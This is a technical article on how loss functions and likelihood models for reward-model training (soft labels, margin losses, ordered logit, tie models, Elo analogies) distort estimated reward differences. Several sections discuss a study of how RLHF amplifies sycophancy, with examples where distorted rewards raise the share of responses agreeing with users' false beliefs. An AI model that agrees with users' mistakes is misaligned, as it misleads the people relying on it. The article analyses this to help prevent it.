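Apple's targets do not correspond to any likelihood, even after multiplying the loss by a constant and giving the grades different weights. As D grows, the binomial model requires an outcome in which every judge prefers a, which would have a label of 1, but Apple's strongest label is 0.95. The average label therefore cannot exceed 0.95, and the estimated reward difference cannot exceed log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If a six-grade scale used the targets 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, a true difference of 4 would be estimated as 2.49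 and a true difference of 6 as 2.87. A reward model trained this way could hardly distinguish a very good response from an extraordinarily good one when each was compared with the same poor alternative.

### Unlimited labels on one pair

With unlimited labels, each loss settles at the D where the average push is zero. For the soft-label loss, this is where s(estimated D) equals the average label. Each step of 0.2 in the evenly spaced labels occurs at one threshold, so the average label is the mean of the five probabilities s(D − t_k). At D = 1 it is

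(0.953 + 0.881 + 0.731 + 0.500 + 0.269) / 5 = 0.667,

and log(0.667/0.333) = 0.69. Averaging five shifted logistic curves gives a flatter curve, which is why the estimate is too small.

The table gives the results for three true differences. The settings in brackets run from the weakest grade to the strongest. The last column shows how much evidence each loss extracts, measured as the number of win-or-lose labels that one graded label can replace at D = 2 if the developer converts the estimate back to the correct unit.

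| Loss | True D = 1 | True D = 2 | True D = 3 | Win-or-lose labels per graded label, D = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled (1, 2, 3) | 1.24 | 2.44 | 3.57 | 1.13 |
| Margin (0, 1, 2) | 1.86 | 3.46 | 4.77 | 1.46 |
| Soft-label (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0.69 | 1.45 | 2.29 | 2.42 |
| Soft-label (0.75, 0.85, 0.95) | 0.73 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.81 |
| Ordered logit, thresholds known | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.73 |

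Ignoring the grade introduces no bias here, because the direction of the labels still follows the Bradley-Terry model, but it wastes information, as the last column shows.

Evenly spaced soft labels keep most of this information, despite having the largest downward bias at D = 1. The scaled loss is meant to use the strength of a preference, but it keeps very little of this information because its weights magnify rare reversals. At D = 2, b is labelled "much better" only 1.8% of the time, but these labels account for 41% of the variance of the push.

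Wang and colleagues' margin loss, with margins of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, would give an estimated difference of 2.72 when the true difference D is 1, and 4.44 when D is 2. As D grows, the margin loss overestimates it by an amount that approaches the largest margin. The scaled loss's overestimate approaches 0.69, while evenly spaced soft labels give an underestimate that approaches 0.84.

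### When a change of unit matters

At small and moderate differences, most of the distortion is a constant scale factor. If each set of estimates is rescaled so that a true difference of 1 comes out as 1, a true difference of 2 comes out as 1.97 under the scaled loss, 1.86 under the margin loss and 2.09 under evenly spaced soft labels. The rescaled estimates are less accurate at a true difference of 3, where they are 2.89, 2.57 and 3.30 respectively.

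These errors don't change the order of the responses, because each loss turns a larger true difference into a larger estimate. Test accuracy would therefore not reveal them, but they would harm reinforcement learning through the factor exp(D/β) in the policy formula. With β = 0.5 and a true difference of 1, training should multiply the odds of the better response by 7.4. The margin loss's estimate of 1.86 makes this factor about 41, and the soft-label estimate of 0.69 makes it about 4.

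A developer can correct much of this by tuning β. Raising it to 0.93 restores the factor of 7.4 under the margin loss, although a pair with a true difference of 2 then gets a factor of 42 instead of 55. Standardising the rewards, as Meta did for Llama 2 before applying the penalty, also removes any uniform rescaling. This may explain why developers have used such different losses without obvious trouble.

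The unit matters more when developers add rewards from separately trained models. Suppose response a is better than response b by 1 in helpfulness and worse by 1.5 in safety, so b should win by 0.5. If the helpfulness model used the margin loss, its difference would be 1.86 instead of 1. If the safety model used plain Bradley-Terry, the sum would then favour a by 1.86 − 1.5 = 0.36, even though each model orders the responses correctly on its own quality.

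Retuning β also leaves a conflict between pairs. If a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, the margin loss for those two pairs is minimized when each difference is 1.86, which makes a's lead over c 3.72. For direct comparisons of a and c, the loss is minimized at 3.46. No set of rewards satisfies all three, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on which pairs annotators compared.

The unit in which the soft-label loss measures reward differences also depends on how annotators use the rating scale. For the cautious annotator, with thresholds at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, evenly spaced labels turn a true difference of 1 into 0.40, compared with 0.69 for the other annotator. Plain Bradley-Terry returns 1 for both, so a developer can pool their labels.

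### The wisdom of the crowd

The best defence of soft labels comes from Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (a different group from Liu, Ge and Zhu, who studied ties). They drop the assumption that annotators perceive a difference and compare it with thresholds. Instead, they assign each grade a number Z between 0 and 1 and make one assumption about the average:

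average of Z over annotators, for a given pair = share of the population that prefers a.

They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Individual annotators can be far off, as long as their labels for every pair average to the true share.

If the condition holds and the share equals s(D), the soft-label loss recovers D exactly. The loss is linear in the label, so its average over annotators depends only on the average label. Any two scales that meet the condition therefore have the same average loss and the same best D. Win-or-lose labels meet it because the share of ones is the share of people who prefer *a*. The binomial model also meets it, because *a* receives an average of 5 × s(D) votes from a panel of five.

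Finer labels then reduce the error from limited data. Suppose 80% of people prefer a. Win-or-lose labels average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. If a middle grade is worth 0.5, the condition also holds when 60% of annotators choose "better" and 40% choose "same". These labels also average 0.8, but their variance is 0.06, so three-eighths as many judgments give the same precision.

The general theorem of Liu, Pan and colleagues concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the losses of the best-fitting reward model in a class can follow random plus and minus signs. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. The theorem compares two scales where the finer label is the average of the coarser one, as 0.75 is the average result of a coin that lands on 1 three times in four and on 0 otherwise. The loss on the finer label is then the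 average of the losses on the possible coarser labels, weighted by their probabilities. A single model chosen to fit noise in these averaged losses cannot fit it better than models chosen separately for each coarser label do on average, so the finer scale never has higher complexity. By this measure, any graded scale that meets the condition is therefore at least as good as win-or-lose labels, and the exact population share would be the best label.

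The theorem compares complexities, which enter upper bounds on the error, so it doesn't establish how much the error itself will fall. A larger concern is whether annotators meet the condition. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that for any scale that includes 0 and 1, and any population share, some pattern of answers satisfies it. In the example with a middle grade, however, nobody chooses b even though 20% of people prefer b. For their experiments, the researchers generated labels from a reward model so that the condition would hold, so they did not test it on people.

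Under the ordered logit, the condition holds only if the label ignores how strongly the annotator preferred one response. The average label is a sum of the curves s(D − t_k), each multiplied by the step in Z at that threshold. This sum equals s(D) at every D only if Z has a single step, from 0 to 1, at the middle threshold. Every grade in favour of a must therefore have the label 1, and every grade in favour of b the label 0. If annotators do work with thresholds, the defence of soft labels supports only plain Bradley-Terry.

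Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest changing the annotation guidelines so that the labels have the right meaning. The guidelines would tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This would give developers a reason for choosing one number over another, which Apple's targets lack. (The paper itself uses 0.75 for this grade in the guideline and 0.8 in the experiments.)

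Even annotators who follow this instruction perfectly could violate the condition. Suppose that 80% of people prefer a in half of the pairs and b in the other half, and that annotators know this but have only their own preference to tell them which kind of pair they are looking at. An annotator who prefers a has an 80% chance of being in the majority. The best estimate of the share that prefers a is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Annotators who prefer b estimate 0.32. For a pair in which 80% really prefer a, the average estimate is

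0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61,

which turns a true difference of 1.39 into 0.44. Sensible guesses lean towards the middle, and averaging them does not remove the lean. The bias shrinks as annotators get better at predicting other people, but a developer would have to measure how well they do it, for example by having many people judge a sample of the same pairs.

The new wording would also change what the grades measure, because nearly unanimous choices would need the strongest grade. If two responses differ only by a spelling mistake, for example, almost everyone would choose the same one, but the HelpSteer2 guidelines call for "slightly better".

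## What happens when the likelihood itself is wrong?

If no parameter values reproduce the true label probabilities, maximum likelihood settles on the values that come closest in a particular sense. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model's grade probabilities q_k from the true ones p_k is

KL = sum of p_k × log(p_k / q_k) over all grades k.

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a. The divergence is 0.026 for a model that predicts 70%, 0.044 for one that predicts 90%, and 0.43 for one that predicts 99%, so it is larger for the overconfident models.

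Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on why training makes chatbots more likely to agree with users' mistakes, use a short identity that shows why training minimises this quantity. For a single pair,

expected loss = entropy of the true labels + KL.

The entropy, −sum of p_k × log p_k, depends only on the annotators, so training can lower only the average KL term, in which each pair is weighted by how often annotators compare it. If the model is right, some set of rewards makes the KL term zero for every pair, whatever the weights. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model fits well at the expense of others.

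### Distorted differences do not add up

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that they click at random in one judgment out of ten. Response a then beats b with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × s(D), which never exceeds 95%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one such pair estimates a true difference of 2 as 1.68 and a true difference of 4 as 2.65. The random clicks therefore shrink the larger difference proportionally more, whereas a mere change of unit would have turned 4 into 3.36, twice 1.68.

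If a leads b by 2 and b leads c by 2, the estimated lead of a over c depends on which pairs the annotators saw.

| Pairs compared | Estimated lead of a over c (true value 4) |
| --- | --- |
| a–b and b–c | 3.36 |
| all three, equally often | 3.05 |
| a–c only | 2.65 |

The margin loss has the same defect, because it also bends differences instead of merely stretching them.

Uneven comparisons can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose annotators compare a only with c, d only with e, and e with c. In true reward, a is 4 above c, d is 1.8 above e, and e is 1.8 above c, so d is 3.6 above c. The fitted rewards put a 2.65 above c and d 3.06 above c, so d gets a higher reward than a even though a is better. The Bradley-Terry model fits all three win rates exactly, so the error can't be detected from win-or-lose labels.

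The order of the fitted rewards is more reliable when all responses are compared against the same distribution of responses. Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair independently from one policy, and the reward model is flexible enough to give every response its own reward. A small increase in one response's reward changes the expected log-likelihood in proportion to that response's true average win rate against the policy's responses minus its fitted average win rate. At the optimum this change is zero, so the two averages match. The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by their true average win rate against that policy, even if the likelihood is wrong. When a true reward exists and win rates rise with D, this is also the order of the true rewards. But many data sets mix batches from successively stronger chatbots, so early and late responses have been compared against different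 distributions.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines scores that don't depend on the comparison schedule. One definition finds the additive scores closest in squared distance to the log-odds for every pair, with equal weight on each pair. For the three responses in the table, this puts a 2.88 above c however often annotators compare each pair. Random clicks still distort the scores. The method also needs a win rate for every pair, including pairs nobody compared, so Frauen and colleagues predict the missing ones with a machine-learning model and correct for its errors. Predicting win rates is easier for a few dozen chatbots than for thousands of responses.

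### The wrong link function

Random clicking is one way to get the link function wrong. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that leaves the link function unspecified. It relies on a "special regressor", a measured quantity that shifts the outcome by a known amount and varies widely enough to outweigh any difference between the items. For basketball results, this is the difference between two teams' recent winning percentages. The method infers the difference in strength from how large the special regressor must be before the other team wins, whatever the distribution of the noise.

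The simulations compared each of 101 items once with every other item. With normal noise, the Bradley-Terry fit overestimated an item of strength 0.46 by 0.17, while the new method's average error was below 0.01. With skewed, two-peaked noise, the Bradley-Terry error was 0.22.

Most of the error in these numbers comes from the unit rather than the shape of the logistic curve. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of 1, but the Bradley-Terry fit assumed 1.8 and could not rescale because the special regressor's weight was fixed. In a third case, the noise was logistic and only its spread was wrong, and the error was 0.21. In all three cases, an item of half the strength had about half the error, as a change of unit would produce. A reward model has no special regressor to fix its unit, so a developer would absorb this kind of error by tuning β. When the logistic model was right in every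 respect, it was more accurate than the new method, with an error of 0.01 compared with −0.07.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers a developer who wants a policy instead of a reward. If the developer fixes how far the policy may drift from its starting point, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy. The link function can therefore remain unknown as long as the data determine reward differences up to a common scale. This is possible because reward differences add up across triples of responses. If two sets of differences both add up this way, and one is an increasing function of the other, then one must be a positive multiple of the other.

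Kallus develops three ways to train the policy directly. The first alternates between fitting an increasing curve from the policy's implied D to the labels and updating the policy. The second estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar implied D. The third trains the policy to give a larger implied D to pairs whose first response won than to pairs whose first response lost.

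To test them, Kallus simulated preferences with the link

½ × [s(4(D − h)) + s(4(D + h))],

where h ranged from 0 to 1.5. All the methods did well at h = 0, where the link is logistic. As h grew, the reward achieved by ordinary DPO fell, while the averaging method performed best throughout. An experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern, although it had only four repetitions and the two curve-fitting methods were noisy. The labels there came from a reward model passed through the same artificial link, so the experiment does not show which link people follow.

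This link has the same form as a forced choice in which annotators flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie. The threshold for calling a tie is 4h in units of the noise. At h = 1.5 the threshold is 6, so annotators would call a tie on 99.5% of equal pairs. The tie rate of one half used earlier corresponds to h = 0.27. The experiments therefore show that a badly wrong link harms the policy, but a mildly wrong one should have a much smaller effect.

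A simple check is to group held-out pairs into bands by their fitted D and plot the actual win rate in each band against s(D). Random clicks make the curve level off at 95%. But the plot can look fine even with the wrong link if the network has distorted the rewards to compensate, as in the example with four responses.

### Judges who use the scale differently

Consider a four-grade scale with "much better" and "slightly better" in each direction. Two judges share the same rewards and label equal numbers of pairs, but one says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 1 and the other only when it exceeds 3. For each judge alone, the log-odds of "a much better" rise by 1 for every unit of D. In the pooled data, the probability of this grade is

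½ × [s(D − 1) + s(D − 3)].

It rises from 31% at D = 1 to 69% at D = 3, so its log-odds go from −0.80 to 0.80, only 0.8 per unit of D. The log-odds that a judge prefers a still rise by exactly 1 per unit of D, because the direction of preference does not depend on the outer thresholds.

An ordered logit with one outer threshold can't reproduce both slopes. If half the pairs have D = 1 and half have D = 3, the closest fit has a threshold of 1.82 and estimates the two differences as 1.00 and 2.65. Plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores the grades, would give the correct 1 and 3. Using the grades therefore introduces a bias here, although it still reduces the error from having few labels.

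The fitted model predicts too many upsets. For pairs with D = 3, it gives the worse response a 6.6% chance of winning, but that response wins only 4.7% of the time. The average loss is only 0.003 above the best possible value, so a developer would need a few thousand held-out judgments to notice the difference.

Looking at judges individually is more effective. Cattelan notes that the thresholds give the probability that a judge picks each grade when two items are equal. In this example, one judge would use a "much better" grade for 54% of equal pairs and the other for 9%. A developer could compare how often annotators use each grade, either by showing them all the same few near-equal pairs or by assigning pairs to them at random. The second method would fail for HelpSteer3 because the two vendors' annotators labelled different kinds of prompts.

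### Grades that express confidence or disagreement

The ordered logit assumes that judges' errors have the same spread for every pair. Sun and colleagues explain that this randomness can come entirely from who happens to judge the pair. But people may agree closely about some pairs and disagree about others. If so, the noise scale c varies from pair to pair in s((D − t_k) / c), the probability of a perceived difference above t_k.

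Two responses might differ by only one spelling mistake, with D = 0.5, c = 0.1 and thresholds at 0, 1 and 2. About 99% of judges prefer the response with the correct spelling, and if the grades record strength, nearly all of them call that response "slightly better". An ordered logit with c = 1 and the same thresholds cannot give "slightly better" a probability above 24.5%, so it will fit this pair badly. Many pairs with unanimous but weak preferences are therefore a sign that c varies.

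If annotators instead use the grade to express how sure they are, they report something closer to D/c, which is 5 for this pair, and 95% of them choose "much better". The ordered logit then fits perfectly with a difference of 5, but that difference measures certainty rather than strength of preference. A trivial correction that everyone notices would earn more reward than a large improvement that is hard to judge. No test of fit can detect this, because the label probabilities are right. A developer could ask about strength and confidence in separate questions, or include pairs with a known trivial difference and see which grade annotators choose.

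Disagreement causes a different problem. Suppose half the readers want a short answer and half want a long one, so D is 3 for one half and −3 for the other. Each response wins half the time, as it would if the two were equally good. But in the six-grade running example, 37% of judgments are "a much better" and 37% are "b much better", compared with 12% each when D = 0 for everybody, and no single D makes both extremes this common.

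In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such splits in two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. For HelpSteer2, they recovered the individual annotations, including those that the published version leaves out because of disagreement, and took preferences from the difference between helpfulness ratings. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

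When the researchers read samples of these pairs, they attributed most of the disagreement to taste or unclear prompts. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in a response contributed in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

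The counts alone don't rule out ordinary noise. If strong preferences start at a threshold of 2, four judges comparing two equal responses will produce strong preferences in both directions 13% of the time. Reading the pairs shows that sensible people could disagree, but it doesn't show that these annotators would make the same choices again. Asking them to judge the same pairs again would separate stable tastes from noise.

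Standard reward models do not capture disagreement between annotators, whatever its cause. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated ratings gave an average reward gap of 1.57 to pairs on which annotators agreed and 1.34 to pairs on which they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could identify the divided pairs. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while guessing would score 0.5.

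Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. The difference between two rewards follows a normal distribution, and fixed thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 separate ties, slight preferences and significant ones. This is a cumulative link model with a spread that varies by pair. It raised the score for spotting divided pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it chose the preferred response as accurately as Bradley-Terry did. An earlier mean-and-variance method, which ignores ties and grades, did worse at both tasks. This makes sense because grades at both extremes reveal a wide spread of opinion, which win-or-lose labels can hardly distinguish from a small difference in reward.

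### Preferences that no single reward can represent

Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the mistake. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no reward can reproduce them under any increasing link function.

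The starting policy produces responses a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the training data consists of pairs of these responses. The table covers the comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Its last column comes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards, which are −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281.

| Pair | Share of these comparisons | Agreeing response wins | Log-odds | Fitted win rate |
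| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a against c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 39.7% |
| a against d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50.2% |
| b against c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47.0% |
| b against d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 57.6% |
| Weighted average | | 48.4% | 0.32 | 48.4% |

If a true reward existed, the average log-odds of 0.32 would equal the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. The fitted Bradley-Terry model instead gives a gap of −0.066, so it scores the correcting responses higher on average.

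The fitted model reverses the average of the log-odds, which one very lopsided pair dominates. The agreeing responses win slightly less than half of their comparisons, and the model reproduces that win rate exactly, for the same reason that it preserves each response's average win rate. A developer who wants the reward to follow the majority of judgments might be content with this result. However, the model still fits individual pairs poorly, with b beating d 58% of the time instead of 98%.

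The ranking also depends on how pairs are sampled. When responses are sampled with the policy's own probabilities, the order from best to worst is c, b, a, d. If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the order would be b, d, c, a, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced data ranks items by their total wins. Response d would move from last place to a close second without any change in anyone's preferences.

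Shapira and colleagues prove that the reversal cannot happen if the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the fitted win rates, and all true and fitted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. In this example ε is 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the average log-odds must exceed 8.8. The guarantee is useful only when the model already fits well and no pair is very one-sided. They found the example to prove a theoretical point, and it does not indicate how often people's preferences form cycles this strong.

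### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that much of this does not matter, because the learned reward only has to be an increasing function of the true one. They make this argument in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their paper on the Bradley-Terry model.

Applying an increasing transformation to the rewards does not change the outcome of picking the best of N samples. Shapira and colleagues show that this procedure multiplies the probability of each response by N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher, and such a transformation leaves u unchanged.

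Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift is different because its outcome depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. In an adaptation of another example from Shapira and colleagues, half of a policy's responses agree with a user's mistake and have a reward of 1. The other half correct it. Of these, nine in ten are clumsy and have a reward of 0, and one in ten is excellent and has a reward of 3. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of the agreeing half by exp(1) = 2.72 and that of the correcting half by 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(3) = 2.91, so the share of agreeing responses falls from 50% to 48%. If a wrong likelihood compresses the reward of 3 to 2, the order of the rewards is the same, but the weight of the correcting half is multiplied by only 1.64 and the share of agreeing responses rises to 62%.

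The argument also depends on the order being correct, but a wrong link function can reverse the order of responses that were compared with different opponents. Sun and colleagues' guarantee about order requires the reward model to match at least 98.4% of the annotators' labels just to ensure that half of all pairs are in the right order. Even a model that gave every response its true reward would match only 73% of win-or-lose labels on pairs with D = 1.

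So order is enough only if the developer does no more than select among samples and the training comparisons give all responses similar opposition.

### Checking a fitted model

**Held-out log-likelihood by grade.** The total loss on held-out pairs can rank two models of the same grades, but it doesn't show how good either one is, because the entropy of the grades is unknown. In the six-grade running example at D = 1, the true model has an average loss of 1.65, compared with 1.79 for a model that gives all six grades equal probability. A more informative check is to divide the pairs into bands of fitted D and compare how often each grade occurs in each band with the frequency the model predicts. Comparing models only on pairs that annotators labelled "much better" is misleading, since a model that always predicted this grade would win. To compare an ordered logit with Bradley-Terry, a developer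 can add up the predicted probabilities of the grades on each side and score only the direction.

**Equal slopes across thresholds.** A separate logistic regression for each threshold can test the ordered logit. Each regression uses the fitted D to predict whether a held-out grade is at least that high. Under the ordered logit, every slope should be 1. In the example with two pooled judges, the slope is 1.21 for the direction of preference and 0.97 for the top grade. Repeating the regressions for each annotator helps to find the cause. If the slopes become equal, separate thresholds for each annotator will solve the problem. If they remain unequal, the more likely cause is the link function or a varying spread of opinion.

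**Additivity over triples.** This test has many annotators judge all three pairs among three responses, then checks whether the log-odds for a–b and b–c add up to the log-odds for a–c. The log-odds must come from raw win rates, because differences between fitted rewards always add up. The test usually requires new labels, since most reward-model data sets compare each response only once. In the random-click example, the sum is 3.36 and the direct value is 2.65, a gap of 0.71. With 100 judgments per pair, the standard error of the gap is about 0.56, too large for a single triple to be convincing. Averaging over 30 similar triples reduces the standard error to 0.10 but requires 9,000 judgments.

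Comparisons among triples of responses help to distinguish a wrong link from the lack of a single true reward. If there is a single true reward and only the link is wrong, then whenever response a is better than b and b is better than c, a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. In that case, a different link can repair the model. If many triples break this rule by more than sampling error, changing the link will not help, and the developer needs a model in which preferences depend on more than one number per response.

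## What have sports ratings and chatbot leaderboards shown?

Sports teams, chess players and chatbots compete repeatedly, so analysts can fit a model to past results, predict the next ones and count the errors. Reward-model data rarely allow this kind of test for a model of ties or grades, because most responses appear in only one comparison.

### Elo's hidden draw rate

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. After every game, a player's rating changes by

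K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the step, and the expected result is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected result of 0.76. If K is 20, this player gains 4.8 points for a win, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. One unit of D is about 174 Elo points.

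Without draws, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to D is 1 − s(D) after a win and −s(D) after a loss. In both cases, this is the result minus the expected result. An Elo update is therefore one training step on one pair, with K as the learning rate. Szczecinski and Djebbi make this point in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) and ask which model of draws would justify the same update when the result is ½.

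The answer is a special case of the Davidson model. Its slope is also the result minus the expected result, but the expected result depends on the tie parameter d:

expected result = (exp(D/2) + d/2) / (exp(D/2) + d + exp(−D/2)).

When d = 2, this simplifies to s(D/2), which is Elo's curve with D measured in a different unit. The only other value of d that gives a logistic curve is 0, where draws never happen. Equal players tie with probability d/(2 + d), which is 1/2 when d = 2, so anyone who applies Elo to games with draws implicitly assumes that equal players draw half the time.

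Real draw rates are often far from one half. In the five English Premier League football seasons from 2009/10, 25.6% of matches were draws, while in American football's National Football League (NFL) the share was 0.1%. The main effect on Elo ratings is to rescale them nearly uniformly. If equal football teams draw 26% of the time, so that d is 0.71, Elo turns true Davidson rating differences of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.73, 1.45 and 2.12. Predictions of draws are less accurate, because Elo's implied draw rate between equal teams is almost twice the real one. Szczecinski and Djebbi correct this by setting d from the observed frequency of draws, which keeps the update just as simple.

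### Grading wins by margin

Elo treats a 1–0 win and a 5–0 win the same. Szczecinski designed G-Elo to use the margin of victory. He sorts goal differences into five or seven grades and applies the adjacent-categories model, so the update is still the result minus the expected result, but a narrow win counts as less than 1.

He estimates each grade's score from home advantage. In a league where every team plays every other team home and away, home and away teams are equally strong on average, so home advantage acts like a small D in favour of the home side in every match. In the adjacent-categories model, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of a grade and its mirror image is proportional to the grade's score times D. He can therefore estimate the scores by comparing how often home and away teams win by the same margin.

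| Winning margin, Premier League | Home wins | Away wins | Log of the ratio | Value of the win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 goal | 21.9% | 15.0% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 goals | 13.4% | 7.6% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 or more goals | 11.4% | 5.1% | 0.80 | 1 |

Evenly spaced values would be 0.67, 0.83 and 1, so even spacing is nearly right for English football. It is less accurate for the NFL, where a win by up to 5 points is worth 0.66, a win by 6 to 10 points is worth 0.75, and a larger win is worth 1. The method assumes small differences between teams and fails if there is no home advantage. A developer could try the same method on graded comparisons by collecting pairs in which one response always comes from the stronger of two chatbots.

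Szczecinski estimated these values from five seasons of each league and tested the ratings on the second half of each of the next five seasons, a total of 950 football matches and 640 NFL games. He scored only the predictions of win, draw or loss, so the grades could help only by making the ratings more accurate. In the table, "league frequencies" gives every game the same probabilities, and a lower log loss is better.

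| | League frequencies | Ratings from win, draw or loss | Ratings from seven grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premier League, average log loss | 1.054 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Premier League, correct predictions | 47.6% | 54.4% | 53.9% |
| NFL, average log loss | 0.688 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| NFL, correct predictions | 55.9% | 63.8% | 66.6% |

Knowing the teams' ratings lowers the log loss in football by 0.080, and grading the wins lowers it by another 0.006. In the NFL, the reductions are 0.058 and 0.008. Szczecinski writes that these small improvements translate into better accuracy, but this is true only of the NFL. The graded ratings predicted 18 more games correctly there and five fewer in football.

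He also tried estimating the values of the grades by maximum likelihood instead of from the frequencies. The results on the test seasons were slightly worse (0.970 instead of 0.968 in football). He suspects overfitting, even though there were 1,900 training matches and only a handful of parameters.

### Margins set by hand

Szczecinski describes how other analysts, including Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), Kovalchik (2020) and the website FiveThirtyEight, put the margin into Elo by hand, making K larger for bigger wins. Multiplying K by a weight has the same effect as multiplying the loss by it, so this method is equivalent to the scaled loss and has the same bias. Suppose K is multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 for wins by one, two or at least three goals. Among Premier League matches with a winner, the home side's advantage in log-odds is 0.52, but the weighted updates would settle at 0.60 because home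 wins tend to be larger than away wins.

The international football federation, FIFA, adjusts the result instead of K. A team that wins a penalty shootout gets ¾ of a point, while the expected result still comes from the ordinary Elo formula. This resembles a soft label, except that the two teams' scores don't add up to 1. A proper soft label would give the loser ¼, but FIFA's only possible scores are 0, ½, ¾ and 1.

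Some margin adjustments are based on a model. Ingram (2021) derived one by treating the margin as normally distributed and each team's skill as uncertain by a fixed amount. Goddard (2005) and several others used cumulative link models for football. Szczecinski's experiments compare G-Elo with ratings that ignore the margin, but not with any of the hand-adjusted versions. They therefore show that margins contain useful information, but not that modelling margins with a likelihood works better than choosing K well.

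### Stronger players draw more

In chess, the chance of a draw between equal players depends on how strong they are, whereas the Davidson model gives every equal pair the same chance. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, Glickman (2025) examined 19,453 tournament games between players within 200 rating points of each other. For the same rating gap, draws were more common the higher the players' average rating, especially among the strongest. Strong players make fewer mistakes, so neither side gets a chance to win.

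Glickman's model keeps the Davidson form but replaces the constant d with

d = exp(β₀ + β₁ × average strength of the two players).

He also allows White's advantage to grow with playing strength. He tested the model on 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019, in which a typical player had about eight games. He measured fit with the deviance information criterion, which is roughly minus twice the log-likelihood plus a penalty for complexity, so lower is better. A model with a constant d and a constant advantage for White scored 44,658. Letting d vary lowered this to 44,086, and letting White's advantage vary as well lowered it to 43,821. Statisticians usually take a difference of more than two or three points as support for the lower-scoring model, but with so many games even a small effect produces a large difference. The total gain of 837 points amounts to about 0.017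 in log loss per game.

The estimated effect is also modest. With white's advantage set aside, two average players draw 24% of their games. For two players rated about 350 points higher, the paper reports 49%, but its formula gives 28%. The 49% comes from a calculation that raises the weight of a draw with the players' strength but leaves the weights of a win and a loss unchanged.

The effect is much larger in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult computers. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, applies the model to 392,658 games from the International Correspondence Chess Federation. The fitted draw rate between equally rated players is 42% at a rating of 1500 and 95% at 2500. When a player rated 2500 faces one rated 2450, Elo's expected result for the stronger player is 0.57, so a draw lowers that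 player's rating even though nearly all such games are drawn. The fitted model's expected result is 0.504, so a draw barely changes the rating.

The federation adopted the system, but not with the best-fitting parameters. Those parameters gave many players with official ratings above 2400 new ratings above 3000, which officials thought members would not accept. Officials also wanted draws between top players to count for more. The version in use since 2023 therefore uses draw rates of 60% and 80% at the two rating levels and changes ratings more slowly.

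In a reward model, Glickman's change would make the probability of a tie depend on the average reward of the two responses as well as on D. DPO could not use such a likelihood directly, because the policy's log-probabilities determine only reward differences. Ties would also provide information about the level of the rewards, which ordinary grades cannot identify. Two prompts with different tie rates would get different average rewards, which would be correct only if ties depended on nothing else about the prompt.

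### Ties at Chatbot Arena

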